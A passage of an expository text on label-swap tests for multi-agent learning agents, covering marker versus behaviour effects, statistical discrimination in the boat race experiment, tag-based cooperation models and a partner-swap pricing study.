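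Theory of Scene depends on labels that other-play would scramble. When the second agent received the list of targets in reverse order, Theory of Scene teams still completed 93.3% of cooperative episodes, while agents that simply reasoned and acted completed none. Without a shared list order, the Theory of Scene agents often sorted the targets by name. Sorting by name could not have given the agents a common order if their designers had named the targets differently.

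## How a label-swap test separates marker from behaviour

The names "Leader" and "Follower" helped two copies of a language model divide up their work. An agent can also use a marker, such as a partner's name or colour, to decide whether to cooperate with that partner. Scores with familiar partners may not reveal this, because each marker was always paired with the same behaviour during training. In a label-swap test, the tester separates the two by swapping the partners' markers but not their behaviour, then measures how the agent responds.

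### Three ways to change labels

Relabelling the whole task applies one symmetry to every agent's observations and actions. If two corridor robots keep right and the tester swaps left and right for both, they keep left and still pass each other. Treutlein and colleagues prove that such a relabelling never changes the expected return, even if it also renumbers the agents. We therefore can't learn anything about the robots' conventions from it, but it is a good check on the testing software. If the average score changes by more than chance would explain, either the relabelling isn't a symmetry or the program has applied it inconsistently.

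Relabelling each agent independently exposes arbitrary conventions. If the tester swaps left and right for only one of the robots, the robots collide. Other-play uses this relabelling during training, but a tester can also apply it to trained agents.

Swapping markers between partners shows whether an agent relies on those markers to identify them. In the corridor where orange robots stop and blue ones keep moving, the tester repaints one orange robot blue and one blue robot orange without changing their software. If a third robot now drives straight at the newly orange robot and hits it, the third robot was relying on colour. The repainted corridor is equivalent to the original, so translating the third robot's policy into the new colours would restore its score. The swap has an effect only because the tester leaves that policy unchanged.

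| Operation | What a changed score implies | What an unchanged score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the whole task for everyone | A mistake in the relabelling | Arbitrary conventions and dependence on markers |
| Relabel each agent independently | An arbitrary convention about those labels | Conventions about anything else, and dependence on markers |
| Exchange partners' markers | Dependence on the markers | Arbitrary conventions about actions and signals |

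A robot can pass one label-swap test and fail another. The robot that keeps right with everyone passes the marker test but fails when left and right are swapped for only one robot. The robot that yields to everyone except orange partners passes that direction test but fails the marker test. Relabelling colours and directions together would lower both robots' scores without showing which labels caused the drop.

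*MAWAM* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for a neural network that controls a team of robots. If all of one robot's data, including its camera images and identity code, is moved to another place in the network's input, only the position of the corresponding commands in the output should change. Changing only the identity code, while keeping the images and the order of the commands the same, tests whether the code itself affects what the robots do.

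### The marker effect and the behaviour effect

Consider an invented test in which an agent meets red and blue partners. Some are cooperators, who return help, and others are defectors, who do not. Let C(m, b) be how often the agent cooperates with a partner that has marker m and behaviour b. Two differences summarise the results:

- **Marker effect:** C(red, b) − C(blue, b), with the same behaviour b in both terms.
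- **Behaviour effect:** C(m, cooperator) − C(m, defector), with the same marker m in both terms.

| | Red partner | Blue partner | Marker effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Defector** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Behaviour effect** | 0.1 | 0.1 | |

Colour affects this agent's choices six times as much as behaviour does, but ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose 90% of cooperators and 10% of defectors are red. The agent then cooperates with cooperators at an average rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and with defectors at 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The gap of 0.58 makes the agent look very good at telling them apart, but only 0.10 of it comes from behaviour. The other 0.48 is the marker effect of 0.6 multiplied by 0.8, the difference between the two groups' shares of red partners.

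*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the same problem with two reinforcement-learning agents in a T-shaped maze. An agent had to turn left or right to collect a reward. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, matched the reward's side. Agent B had trained with all four combinations of floor and side. In ordinary tests, both agents turned left about 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left. The researchers then chose the reward's side independently of the floor. Agent B still turned left 99.6% of the time when the reward was there, but agent A did so only 53.6% of the time. When the researchers changed the floor type, it determined agent A's turn in about 99% of cases and had almost no effect on agent B's. The floor here corresponds to a partner's marker, and the reward's location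 to the partner's behaviour.

If all four combinations of colour and behaviour already occur in ordinary play, a tester can estimate the effects from existing records. For cooperators and defectors separately, the tester computes the agent's cooperation rate with each colour, then averages the two rates with equal weight. In the invented example, this gives 0.6 with cooperators and 0.5 with defectors, which recovers the behaviour effect of 0.1. But the estimate is wrong if red partners differ in some other way, for instance by usually starting closer to the agent. A swap avoids this problem because the same partner appears in both colours.

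The marker effect can depend on the partner's behaviour, and the behaviour effect can depend on the marker. For example, an agent might cooperate 90% of the time with red cooperators and 10% of the time with everyone else. Its marker effect is then 0.8 among cooperators and 0 among defectors, so the average of 0.4 is inaccurate for both groups. Testers should therefore report the cooperation rate for all four combinations of marker and behaviour.

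The cells also help identify agents that pass because they treat everyone alike. An agent that never cooperates has no marker effect, but it has no behaviour effect either. Thakur and Singhal trained teams of four agents to be insensitive to the order in which the network listed them, and found an extreme case. In one training run, all four agents chose the same action at every step, so shuffling the list changed nothing. This team also had the highest return of the six they compared, so neither the shuffle test nor the return would have revealed the problem.

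### The agent's own marker

If the tested agent is always red, a preference for red partners looks the same as a preference for partners of its own colour, so the tester has to repaint the agent too. Suppose the marker effect, still calculated as red minus blue, is 0.6 when the agent is red. If it remains 0.6 when the agent is blue, the agent prefers red. If it becomes −0.6, the agent prefers its own colour.

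An agent can also prefer both red and its own colour. Let E_red be the marker effect when the agent itself is red, and E_blue the effect when it is blue. The preference for red is (E_red + E_blue)/2, and the preference for its own colour is (E_red − E_blue)/2. For example, if E_red is 0.6 and E_blue is 0.2, the preference for red is 0.4 and the preference for its own colour is 0.2.

This test works only if the agent can observe its own marker. If a robot's forward-facing camera never sees the robot's own paint, repainting the robot can't directly change its choices. Repainting could still change how partners treat the robot, so the tester should use partners that ignore colour.

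Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied language-model agents that belonged to arbitrarily named groups and divided points between members of different groups. After a scripted move to another group, agents built on 14 of 15 OpenAI models favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. A fixed preference for one group name would not have changed with the move. But the script also gave the agents further history in the new group, so their own label was not the only thing that changed.

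### Timing, memory and fixed behaviour

The simplest design swaps the markers before an episode starts. The agent's first decision can then depend on the partner's marker but not on its behaviour, because the partner has not acted yet. Later decisions can depend on both, so the tester should calculate the marker effect separately for each round. If the effect starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.1 after five rounds, the agent bases its first guess on the marker and then learns from what the partner does. If the effect stays at 0.6, experience with the partner has not reduced the agent's reliance on the marker.

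When an agent has memory, its response to a swap during an episode may only show that it uses colour to identify partners. Suppose a red partner has helped five times, a blue one has refused five times, and they then exchange colours. An agent that remembers partners by colour will now help the one that refused. Identifying partners by colour is reasonable if nothing else distinguishes them, and the result is not evidence of a general preference for red. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) separates these uses of colour in a boat race experiment by giving each player a colour and a random badge that lasts for one episode.

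Simulation allows a very close comparison of behaviour with and without a swap. Déletang and colleagues fix the random seed, replay an episode up to a chosen step and then continue it in two branches. In a label-swap test, the partners would exchange markers in only one branch. Déletang and colleagues also point out that an agent may store information in its surroundings instead of in its memory. For example, a robot might move to one side of the corridor on meeting an orange partner. Its position would still reflect the first colour after a swap, even if the tester had erased its memory.

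A tester can hold the partner's behaviour fixed by keeping its policy or by replaying its recorded actions. A partner with a fixed policy still reacts to the agent, so a small marker effect can grow. For example, if the agent hesitates because the partner is blue, the partner may stop helping, which gives the agent a good reason to withdraw. Replaying recorded actions prevents this feedback, but those actions may make little sense once the agent does something new. Measuring the agent's first decision after the swap avoids both problems. If the partner might react to its own colour, the tester can change that colour only in the tested agent's observations.

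A label-swap test can mislead if agents have other clues to identity. In Chen's experiment, agents kept favouring members of their own group after the group labels had disappeared. They may not have acquired a lasting preference for the group, because they could still recognise individuals by names such as "A7". When the same candidates appeared under new names, the favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of 15 models. A tester who swaps the paint on robots but leaves their serial numbers in place could make the opposite mistake and conclude that identity does not matter.

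### Deserved reputations and real roles

A marker effect is sometimes justified. If cooperators and defectors are equally common, and 90% of cooperators but only 10% of defectors are red, a red stranger has a 90% chance of being a cooperator. It is then sensible for the agent to rely on colour at first, and the test should measure how quickly it stops doing so.

Suppose cooperators help in 80% of rounds and defectors in 20%. A refusal is four times as likely from a defector, so each refusal divides the odds that the partner is a cooperator by four. The odds start at 9 to 1 for a red partner. They fall to 9 to 4 after one refusal and 9 to 16 after two, when the probability that the partner is a cooperator is 36%. An agent that still cooperates 80% of the time with a red partner after ten refusals gives colour far too much weight.

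Chen tested this kind of conflict by giving agents a scripted history. In it, the groups favoured their own members, but one member of the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. With the group labels hidden, agents on the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more points to the generous outsider, while those on the four smallest favoured the stingy member of their own group. Showing the labels changed the result for some mid-sized models. GPT-4o favoured the outsider by 1.3 points out of 10 without labels, but favoured its own group by 1.4 with them. The two recipients' records were the same in both conditions, so the labels caused the reversal.

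Some labels specify an agent's job. In one simulated task used by Fan and colleagues, one robot arm handles a piece of meat while another holds a lid, and each receives a label for its job. Swapping these labels at test time, without moving the arms or their cameras, reduced success from 78% to 0%. In a task with two camera holders and an arm that presents the meat, a label swap reduced success from 100% to 0%. Because the network needs the labels to determine which arm does what, these failures do not show an arbitrary dependence on identity.

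The network has a separate code for each arm's identity, and Fan and colleagues reassigned these codes at random during training so that no code stayed with one job. In the task with the lid, the success rate was 78% with random reassignment and 43% when each arm kept the same code. Random reassignment also raised success from 84% to 100% in a task where two arms lift a barrier, but changed it by only one or two percentage points in two other tasks.

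### Combinations the agent has never met

If every red partner in training cooperated, a red defector is a new combination, and the agent may respond badly because it is unfamiliar rather than because the agent prefers red. Agent A in the maze was easy to interpret because its turns followed the floor almost perfectly even in new combinations, whereas erratic behaviour would have been harder to explain.

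A tester can include a few unusual combinations in training, but this produces a different agent and may remove the dependence under study. The tester can instead compare the swap with an equally unfamiliar change that should not matter, such as a new wall colour. If the new wall colour disrupts cooperation as much as swapping the partners' colours does, the agent may simply be sensitive to anything new.

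Removing markers can create even stranger inputs. Fan and colleagues studied a network that predicts future camera images along with the robots' movements. When they left the places for these images filled with random noise, four arms still passed a shoe down a line in 98% of trials. Deleting those places from the input reduced success to 0%, so the network needed the places even though it did not need finished images in them. Similarly, a robot that fails with an unpainted partner may depend on its partner having some colour rather than a particular one. A swap avoids this problem by using only markers the agent has already encountered.

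### Swapping partners in a pricing game

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) exchanged trained agents' partners instead of their labels. In their game, two firms sell similar products and simultaneously choose one of 33 prices. Each agent maximises its own firm's profit rather than a shared reward, but both firms earn more if both keep prices high. The agents learn a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation.

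During training, agent A always faced B, and C always faced D. The researchers then froze the agents' policies and paired A with C and B with D. They measured the outcome as

Δ = (π − π_Nash) / (π_monopoly − π_Nash),

where π is the firms' average profit. A score of 0 means that the firms earn what they would at the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. A score of 1 means that they earn as much as a single owner of both firms could. Random pricing scores about 0.38. A high Δ is good for the firms and bad for their customers.

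Exchanging partners lowered Δ by 0.337 (95% confidence interval 0.240 to 0.435) when agents could see their rival's last price, but by only 0.001 when they could not. The firms' joint profit is 0.446 at Δ = 0 and 0.675 at Δ = 1, so it fell by about 0.077 when prices were visible. These exploratory results come from 25 sets of runs with agents that used only the table. An earlier preregistered test used agents that also contained a small language model, which could not change the prices measured in the test. Their Δ fell by 0.177 on average, or by about 0.33 with visible prices and 0.02 with hidden ones.

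When prices are hidden, a frozen agent receives no information about its rival, so it sets the same prices after the exchange as before. The exchange only changes which agents' prices appear together in a market, so the hidden-price result does not show that those agents had learned to work with anyone. When prices are visible, a different rival can lead the agent to situations it rarely met with its old partner, and both firms' prices can change.

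Even the larger drop is an effect of behaviour, not of a marker, because exchanging partners replaced B's pricing policy with C's. "Visible" refers to the rival's recent prices, and these agents have no other way of recognising one another. If B and C had exchanged name tags but kept their policies, A would have behaved as before. In a game with markers, exchanging partners would usually change both marker and behaviour. In the invented example, replacing the red cooperator with a blue defector lowers cooperation from 0.9 to 0.2, but one cannot tell from the total drop of 0.7 that 0.6 comes from colour and 0.1 from behaviour.

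The pricing test also can't show that A had adapted specifically to B. Arslan and colleagues paired agents with strangers from other sets of runs, again with visible prices. Agents that had kept one partner lost 0.280, and agents that had changed partners throughout training lost 0.184. The difference was too uncertain to establish that training with a permanent partner makes agents do worse against a stranger. Most of the loss may come from facing any unfamiliar rival.

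### Sham swaps and permutation tests

A sham swap follows every step of a real swap but leaves the agent with the same information, for example by exchanging the paint of two red robots. If the agent's behaviour still changes, the interruption or ordinary randomness caused the change.

Arslan and colleagues used this kind of control in a separate test, where they forced one firm to cut its price and watched its rival. They also ran an untouched copy of the market, called the sham branch, from the same starting point. In more than 60% of the cases they examined, prices in at least one sham branch kept cycling or drifting. A tester who watched only the market with the forced cut could have mistaken such movement for a reaction to the cut.

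The same test shows why experimenters need to check that the agent can detect a change. The agents saw only which of four ranges a price fell into. In 43% of the tests with visible prices, the forced cut left the price in the same range, so the rival could not detect it and never responded. The rival responded in 95% of the other tests. A label swap can fail in the same way if the partner is out of view or the agent's camera can't distinguish the two colours.

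A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce the measured effect. If a swap has no effect, each training run's score is as likely to rise by a given amount as to fall by it. The tester therefore recalculates the average change for every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the runs' changes, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the measured average. With 20 runs, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about one million.

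The training run is usually the right unit of analysis, because thousands of episodes with one agent still provide data on only one agent. Even separate runs may be related. When Arslan and colleagues counted 20 runs individually, the preregistered partner swap gave a p-value of 0.0003. But the runs came from five blocks, and those in the same block started from identical network settings. Counting blocks instead gave a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, the smallest that five blocks can produce in a one-sided test.

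Agents in one training run may learn to prefer red and those in another to prefer blue, so marker effects of 0.6 and −0.6 average to zero even though both agents depend heavily on colour. The tester can instead average the absolute values of the effects. Chance alone makes this average greater than zero, so the tester should compare it with results from shuffled data. The tester repeatedly shuffles the recorded colours within each run, keeping encounters with cooperators separate from those with defectors, and recalculates the effect after each shuffle.

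### Marker swaps on trained agents

Few published experiments have tested agents trained by reinforcement learning by swapping their partners' markers while keeping the partners' behaviour fixed. Thakur and Singhal's shuffle comes close, but it changed identity codes and list positions together. The boat race study tests trained agents with new partners whose colour and behaviour are unrelated. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shuffles the model names that language-model agents see.

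In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) studied agents that could learn to recognise one another. Four agents gathered two kinds of food by day and met at a campfire at night, where they learned to trade in pairs. Each agent received every other agent's position and food through a separate set of inputs, so it could tell the others apart.

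The researchers then kept each agent's usual partner away from the campfire to see whether it would trade with a member of the other pair. Usual partners exchanged about 4.5 units of each food over three nights, close to the practical maximum. With other partners, some agents traded nearly as much, some exchanged only half a unit and many did not trade at all. Because this test swapped partners, an agent that refused might have recognised the newcomer as someone else or failed to fit in with the newcomer's way of trading.

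In another test, Garbus and Pollack took control of outsiders and tried to steal food while a pair was trading. Some pairs guarded their food against one outsider but ignored another. Because the researchers controlled both outsiders, this difference is more direct evidence that the pairs responded to identity. However, they gave no figures for the difference and did not say that the two outsiders made identical moves. Because identity is a separate input, researchers could test its effect directly by swapping the identity data of two potential partners. This would change who the partners appeared to be without changing where they stood, what they carried or how they traded.

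## When reinforcement learners choose partners by colour

A label-swap test can show that an agent responds to its partners' markers, but not how it came to do so. The marker may have predicted behaviour during training. It may help a population agree on which convention applies to whom. It may also have spread together with a habit of helping others who carry it. The first two processes don't require agents to prefer their own group, but the best-known model of the third assumes that they do.

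### Colour as evidence about behaviour

Statistical discrimination means choosing individuals by an easily visible feature because it has correlated with something important that is harder to see. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how employers judge applicants whose ability they can't yet observe. They distinguish it from taste-based discrimination, an intrinsic preference for one group over another. A corridor robot of any colour discriminates statistically if it avoids orange partners because orange robots used to block its way.

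The correlation can arise by chance in the learner's own experience. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models recommend people for 40 jobs. One applicant from each of four invented groups applied for each job, and the model then learned whether its choice had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the models still gave different groups different types of job. The researchers measured this on an index that is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly over four job types and 2 if each group gets only one type. Random hiring scored 0.25, human participants 0.84, and the leading models of the time 1.39 on average.

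The pattern varied between runs about as much as it did for people, so the group names do not explain it. As in the lever game, many choices were equally good, and which one the models settled on depended on early luck. Repeating an early success did not lower the models' average reward, so the feedback gave them little reason to try other groups.

### Colour as a guide to conventions

*The emergence of segregation* (Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez, 2020) simulated 500 agents, each with one of two fixed markers. Agents met in pairs and chose between two actions. Both received 1.5 points if their actions matched and 1 point if they did not. Each agent had separate action probabilities for partners with its own marker and partners with the other marker. An agent became more likely to repeat an action after a payoff above a fixed aspiration level, and less likely after a payoff below it.

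With aspirations between 1 and 1.25, the agents learned to match almost every time. In the corridor example, pairs of orange robots might keep right, pairs of blue robots might keep left, and mixed pairs might keep right. An agent has to notice whether its partner shares its marker, but matching with its own group earns no more than matching with the other group. Agents with lower aspirations matched only half the time because any outcome satisfied them. Agents with higher aspirations also matched only half the time, because their disappointments outweighed their successes.

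Markers lost this role when one action gave a higher reward than the other. Agents whose aspirations were not too high then all chose the better action, whatever their partner's marker. Markers of this kind therefore matter only when several conventions are equally good, which is also when self-play settles on arbitrary ones.

### Tags that spread with a strategy

Evolutionary models use the word "tag" for a marker that offspring inherit. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents, each with a tag t between 0 and 1 and a tolerance T of at least 0. Agent A helps agent B only if their tags are close enough:

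|t_A − t_B| ≤ T_A.

When one agent helps another, the helper loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1 point. In each generation, every agent has three chances to help a randomly chosen agent. It then compares its score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer's tag and tolerance pass to the next generation, with occasional mutations. Agents helped in 73.6% of encounters, even though they remember nothing about each other.

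Helping spreads because agents inherit tags and tolerances together. By chance, a few agents with similar tags and low tolerances start to help one another but few others, so they score well and multiply. Soon 75–80% of the population has nearly the same tag. The group remains vulnerable to free riders. If most agents have tags near 0.40 and a tolerance of 0.02, a mutant with a tag of 0.41 and a tolerance of 0 receives help from nearly everyone and gives almost none. Its descendants displace the old group, and helping falls sharply, then recovers once there are enough of these descendants to help each other.

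The model depends on agents with identical tags always helping each other, which they must do because tolerance can't be negative. McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011), in *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, describe a later version in which cooperation disappeared when agents could refuse to help others with identical tags. They also cite work in which cooperation survived without the assumption if tags mutated faster than strategies. Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, likewise report that tags may not sustain widespread cooperation without an existing bias towards similar others.

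McAvity and colleagues removed the comparison with an agent's own tag. Their agents live on a grid and inherit a tag and a list of which tags to help. Because offspring settle next to their parents, neighbours often have the same tag and the same list. Clusters formed in which agents helped only holders of their own tag, although no agent ever checked its own tag. If a tester changed one of these agents' tags but not its list, it would keep helping holders of the same tag as before.

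Tags differ from direct evidence of how a partner makes decisions. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two players see a noisy measure of how different their policies are, and each cooperates if the measure is below its own threshold. Suppose cooperating gives the partner 3 points, defecting gives the defector 1, the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, and both thresholds are 1. Both players then always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold by 0.1, it defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2 points on average. But this also raises the measured difference, so its partner defects 10% of the time and the player loses 0.3 points on average. A player can't exploit this signal the way a mutant can exploit a tag, because changing its policy also changes the signal.

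### The boat race

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues designed their 2021 boat race to study statistical discrimination in reinforcement learners. Colours in the experiment are fixed and agents don't copy one another, so a colour can't spread along with a strategy.

Six players repeatedly cross a river to collect apples, each worth a reward. They must cross in pairs, an idea taken from Hume's example of two rowers. Before each race, players have 65 time steps to move around while barriers block the boats. Once two players have taken a boat, no one else can get in. The rowing phase then lasts 230 steps, and anyone who fails to cross in time is out for the rest of the episode.

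Each rower can paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat moves one cell every three steps. Flailing has only a 10% chance of moving the boat at each step, but doesn't depend on the partner. A rower who paddles while their partner flails loses 0.5 points. Flailing is therefore safer but slower than cooperating by paddling.

This makes the race a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can catch smaller prey alone. The researchers illustrate it with these payoffs for the player in the row:

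| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 1 | P = 1 |

Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gains nothing by defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the partner cooperates more than a third of the time. The boat race has similar incentives. A player who joined three paddlers and two flailers earned about 800 points by always paddling and 490 by always flailing, but flailing earned more when paddlers were rare.

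Every player is purple or teal and keeps that colour in all episodes. Each also wears a badge with a random pattern of four dark or light pixels, which identifies it for one episode. An agent can use the badge to remember who paddled well in an earlier race in the same episode, but not to recognise anyone in the next one.

### What choosing by colour costs

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues estimated the value of paying attention to behaviour by comparing four simple rules. Let ρ be the probability that a partner of the preferred colour cooperates, and let k be the number of rounds.

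- **Colour alone:** Choose partners by colour, always cooperate and never leave a partner. The expected total is k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S).
- **Leave defectors:** Start in the same way, but replace any partner who defects. The expected total is kR − [(1 − ρ)/ρ][1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ](R − S).
- **Watch everyone:** Choose the first partner by colour, observe all the players during the first round, and choose only cooperators afterwards. The expected total is (k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S.
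- **Full knowledge:** Choose a cooperator every time. The total is kR.

In the formula for leaving defectors, [(1 − ρ)/ρ][1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ] is the expected number of defectors the player meets before finding a cooperator or running out of rounds. The player loses R − S points for each one. With ρ = 1/2 and eight rounds, the player meets an average of 255/256 defectors and loses about 3 of the possible 24 points.

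| Rule, with ρ = 1/2 | Two rounds | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 3 | 12 |
| Leave defectors | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| Watch everyone | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Full knowledge | 6 | 24 |

Over eight rounds, a player who leaves defectors recovers most of the points lost by relying on colour alone. Watching everyone adds only 1.5 more points and requires much more attention and memory.

These gains shrink when colour predicts cooperation well. If 90% of partners of the preferred colour cooperate, choosing by colour alone earns 21.6 points over eight rounds and leaving defectors earns 23.7. If all of them cooperate, every rule earns 24. An agent trained where colour is reliable therefore gains little by learning to judge partners individually, even if it can.

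The formulas assume that another partner of the preferred colour is always available and that each new partner is a stranger. In the boat race there are only five other players, and the preferred ones may already have partners.

### Biased communities and unbiased tests

The researchers first trained partners, which they called bots, to have fixed habits. One group received an extra 5 points for each paddle and lost 5 for each flail, and the other group received the reverse. In 350 test episodes, the paddlers never flailed and the flailers paddled only twice. The researchers then froze the bots to stop them from learning further.

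Each new agent trained in a community of 20 bots, which always included ten purple bots, ten teal bots, ten cooperators and ten defectors. Only the link between colour and strategy varied:

| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Purple** | n | 10 − n |
| **Teal** | 10 − n | n |

The researchers used every value of n from 0 to 10, which gave eleven communities. At n = 5, a bot's colour did not predict whether it cooperated. At n = 8, 80% of purple bots and 20% of teal bots cooperated. At n = 10, every purple bot cooperated and every teal bot defected, and at n = 0 the pattern was reversed. Five bots from the community joined the agent in each training episode.

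The researchers used four agent designs. Each used one of two learning methods, A3C or the more advanced V-MPO, with or without a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one time step to the next. For each design, the researchers trained one purple and one teal agent in every community, once with two races per episode and once with eight, for a total of 44 agents per design and 176 overall.

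Each trained agent then played 50 episodes with bots it had never encountered. Colour and strategy were unrelated among these bots, so choosing partners by colour no longer helped an agent that still did it.

### The discrimination index

For each agent, the researchers counted how often it shared a boat with each type of bot. Let P with two subscripts be such a count, with p for purple, t for teal, c for cooperator and d for defector. The discrimination index is

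D = |P_pc − P_tc| + |P_pd − P_td| − |P_pc − P_pd| − |P_tc − P_td|.

The first two terms compare colours with strategy held fixed, and the last two compare strategies with colour held fixed. A positive index means the agent's partners differed more by colour than by behaviour.

Suppose an agent shares 50 boats with 20 purple cooperators, 18 purple defectors, 5 teal cooperators and 7 teal defectors. Its index is 15 + 11 − 2 − 2 = 22. In simulations by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 95% of index values fell between 28 and 48 for a player who always took the preferred colour when possible, between −48 and −28 for one who always took cooperators when possible, and between −10 and 10 for one who chose at random.

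The index subtracts one influence from the other, so it can be zero even when both are strong. An agent that shared all 50 boats with purple cooperators would score 50 + 0 − 50 − 0 = 0, despite being selective about both colour and behaviour. Reporting the marker effect and the behaviour effect separately avoids this problem. The index also uses counts rather than proportions, so an agent that rarely boards a boat will score close to zero. Because a boat needs two rowers, the counts also depend on the bots' choices.

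### First and last races

The table gives the average index for agents with and without memory.

| Agents | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, two races | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Memory, two races | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| No memory, eight races | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Memory, eight races | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Several of these figures fall within the range for random choice, but that range applies to a single agent, while the table averages agents from all levels of training bias, including those for which colour had been useless. Agents from unbiased communities had a slightly negative index in the last race. Agents from the most biased communities often scored as high as a simulated player who chose only by colour. The low averages therefore do not mean that all the agents chose at random.

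Between the first and last of the eight races, the index fell by 2.2 for agents with memory and rose by 4.4 for agents without it. Agents without memory could not have remembered who paddled, so something else must have caused the rise, such as changes in who was still in the race or where the others were waiting. Such changes could have affected both groups, so the difference of 6.6 is probably a better estimate of memory's contribution than the fall of 2.2 alone.

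Agents trained with eight races also discriminated less than those trained with two. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated interaction reduces the incentive to discriminate. But the difference was already present in the first race, before an agent had seen anyone row, and also appeared in agents without memory. Another possible cause is that agents in the eight-race episodes met about a quarter as many different groups of bots, because their episodes were four times as long and all agents trained for the same number of time steps.

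### A gradual response to bias

The index rose roughly linearly with the strength of the link between colour and strategy in training. The payoff model predicts something closer to a jump. If 60% of purple bots and 40% of teal bots cooperate, a player who relies on colour earns 1.8 points per round with purple partners and 1.2 with teal ones, so it should choose purple whenever possible, just as it would if the figures were 100% and 0%.

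Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the agents were hedging, since the five bots in an episode may not reflect the whole community. Incomplete learning could also produce a straight line, because the difference in reward between the colours grows in proportion to the bias, and an agent with limited training may develop a preference that grows with that difference.

Under either explanation, reducing a correlation helps even if designers don't remove it completely. Each reduction in training bias made the agents discriminate less, whereas under the payoff model small reductions would change nothing.

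### Why memory helped only partly

An agent with eight races could have rowed once with each of the other five players and spent the other three races with the best of them. None of the agents came close to this. Even with V-MPO and memory, they behaved more like a player who chooses partners by colour alone than one who leaves defectors.

Reliance on colour doesn't fully explain the agents' failure to judge partners by behaviour. In the unbiased communities, colour was useless from the start and learning from behaviour had its full value. Agents from those communities didn't choose by colour, but their index was only slightly negative, far from the range of −48 to −28 for someone who reliably finds cooperators.

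The task made it hard to choose partners by their behaviour. An agent had to see a small badge, connect it with a rowing style, and find the same badge again before the next race, while colour was always obvious. The training method may have made this harder, because it adjusted the memory over stretches of 100 time steps and a full race lasts 300. The memory could hold information for longer than that, but training gave little direct credit for remembering something from one race that became useful only in the next.

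The agents' rowing also suggests that they made limited use of their partners' behaviour. In the first race, an agent's flailing correlated with its partner's at only 0.06 or 0.07 for the designs with memory, compared with 0.21 and 0.26 for those without. So the agents with memory were no better at matching a defector's rowing style, at least in that race.

### What the design cannot show

The experiment gives good evidence that training bias made these agents choose by colour, because it varied the bias while keeping the numbers of purple bots, teal bots, cooperators and defectors constant. The result for agents from unbiased communities also counts against a strong built-in preference for their own colour, which would have given them a positive index. But the researchers trained only one agent for each combination of design, colour, community and number of races, so they can't separate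 the effect of one community from the luck of a single training run, although the trend across all eleven is clear.

Colour was easier to see than the badge and more stable over time. A version with large badges and faint colours would help determine whether the agents failed to notice individuals or failed to remember them. Using frozen bots also ruled out feedback between learners. A rejected defector could not start paddling to win partners, and a cooperator of the unpopular colour could not stop cooperating. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues do not claim that their model explains racism or other human discrimination, in which statistical discrimination is probably only one factor.

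The agents were also small by current standards, with two image-processing layers, two ordinary layers of 64 units and, in the designs with memory, an LSTM of 128 units. These 2021 agents failed to learn from behaviour, but larger ones might find the same task easy. Larger agents would still have an incentive to rely on colour in a biased community, since that incentive comes from the payoffs rather than the network.

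### Later experiments

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning, includes the eight-race version of the boat race, so other researchers can test newer agents on it. The most similar later experiments use different tasks.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) studied agents that choose partners for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When agents saw only an opponent's last action, also showing them the opponent's identity changed their behaviour considerably and made cooperation harder to establish. A cooperator had to learn which of many opponents to trust, while a defector could profit by learning to exploit just one. Agents that saw the last five or ten actions relied less on identity. As in the boat race, better access to a partner's record reduced reliance on who the partner was, but these agents were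 given the record and did not have to remember it.

*Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024) examined whether learners can treat others as individuals when given enough information. In its simulations, agents are skilled at either chopping or mining, and another learner, the market decider, predicts which they will do. When each agent had a unique identity code, the decider's predictions matched the agents' skills 95% of the time. So if the decider stereotypes agents in the paper's other conditions, it is unlikely to be because it can't learn about so many individuals.

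The decider's accuracy stayed at 50% for agents it had not observed, because their codes had no connection with anyone it knew. A group label would apply to newcomers too. If most members of a group are miners, a decider that has learned this can predict a newcomer's skill better than chance, but it will be wrong about every chopper who joins the group.

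## Shuffled labels among language-model agents

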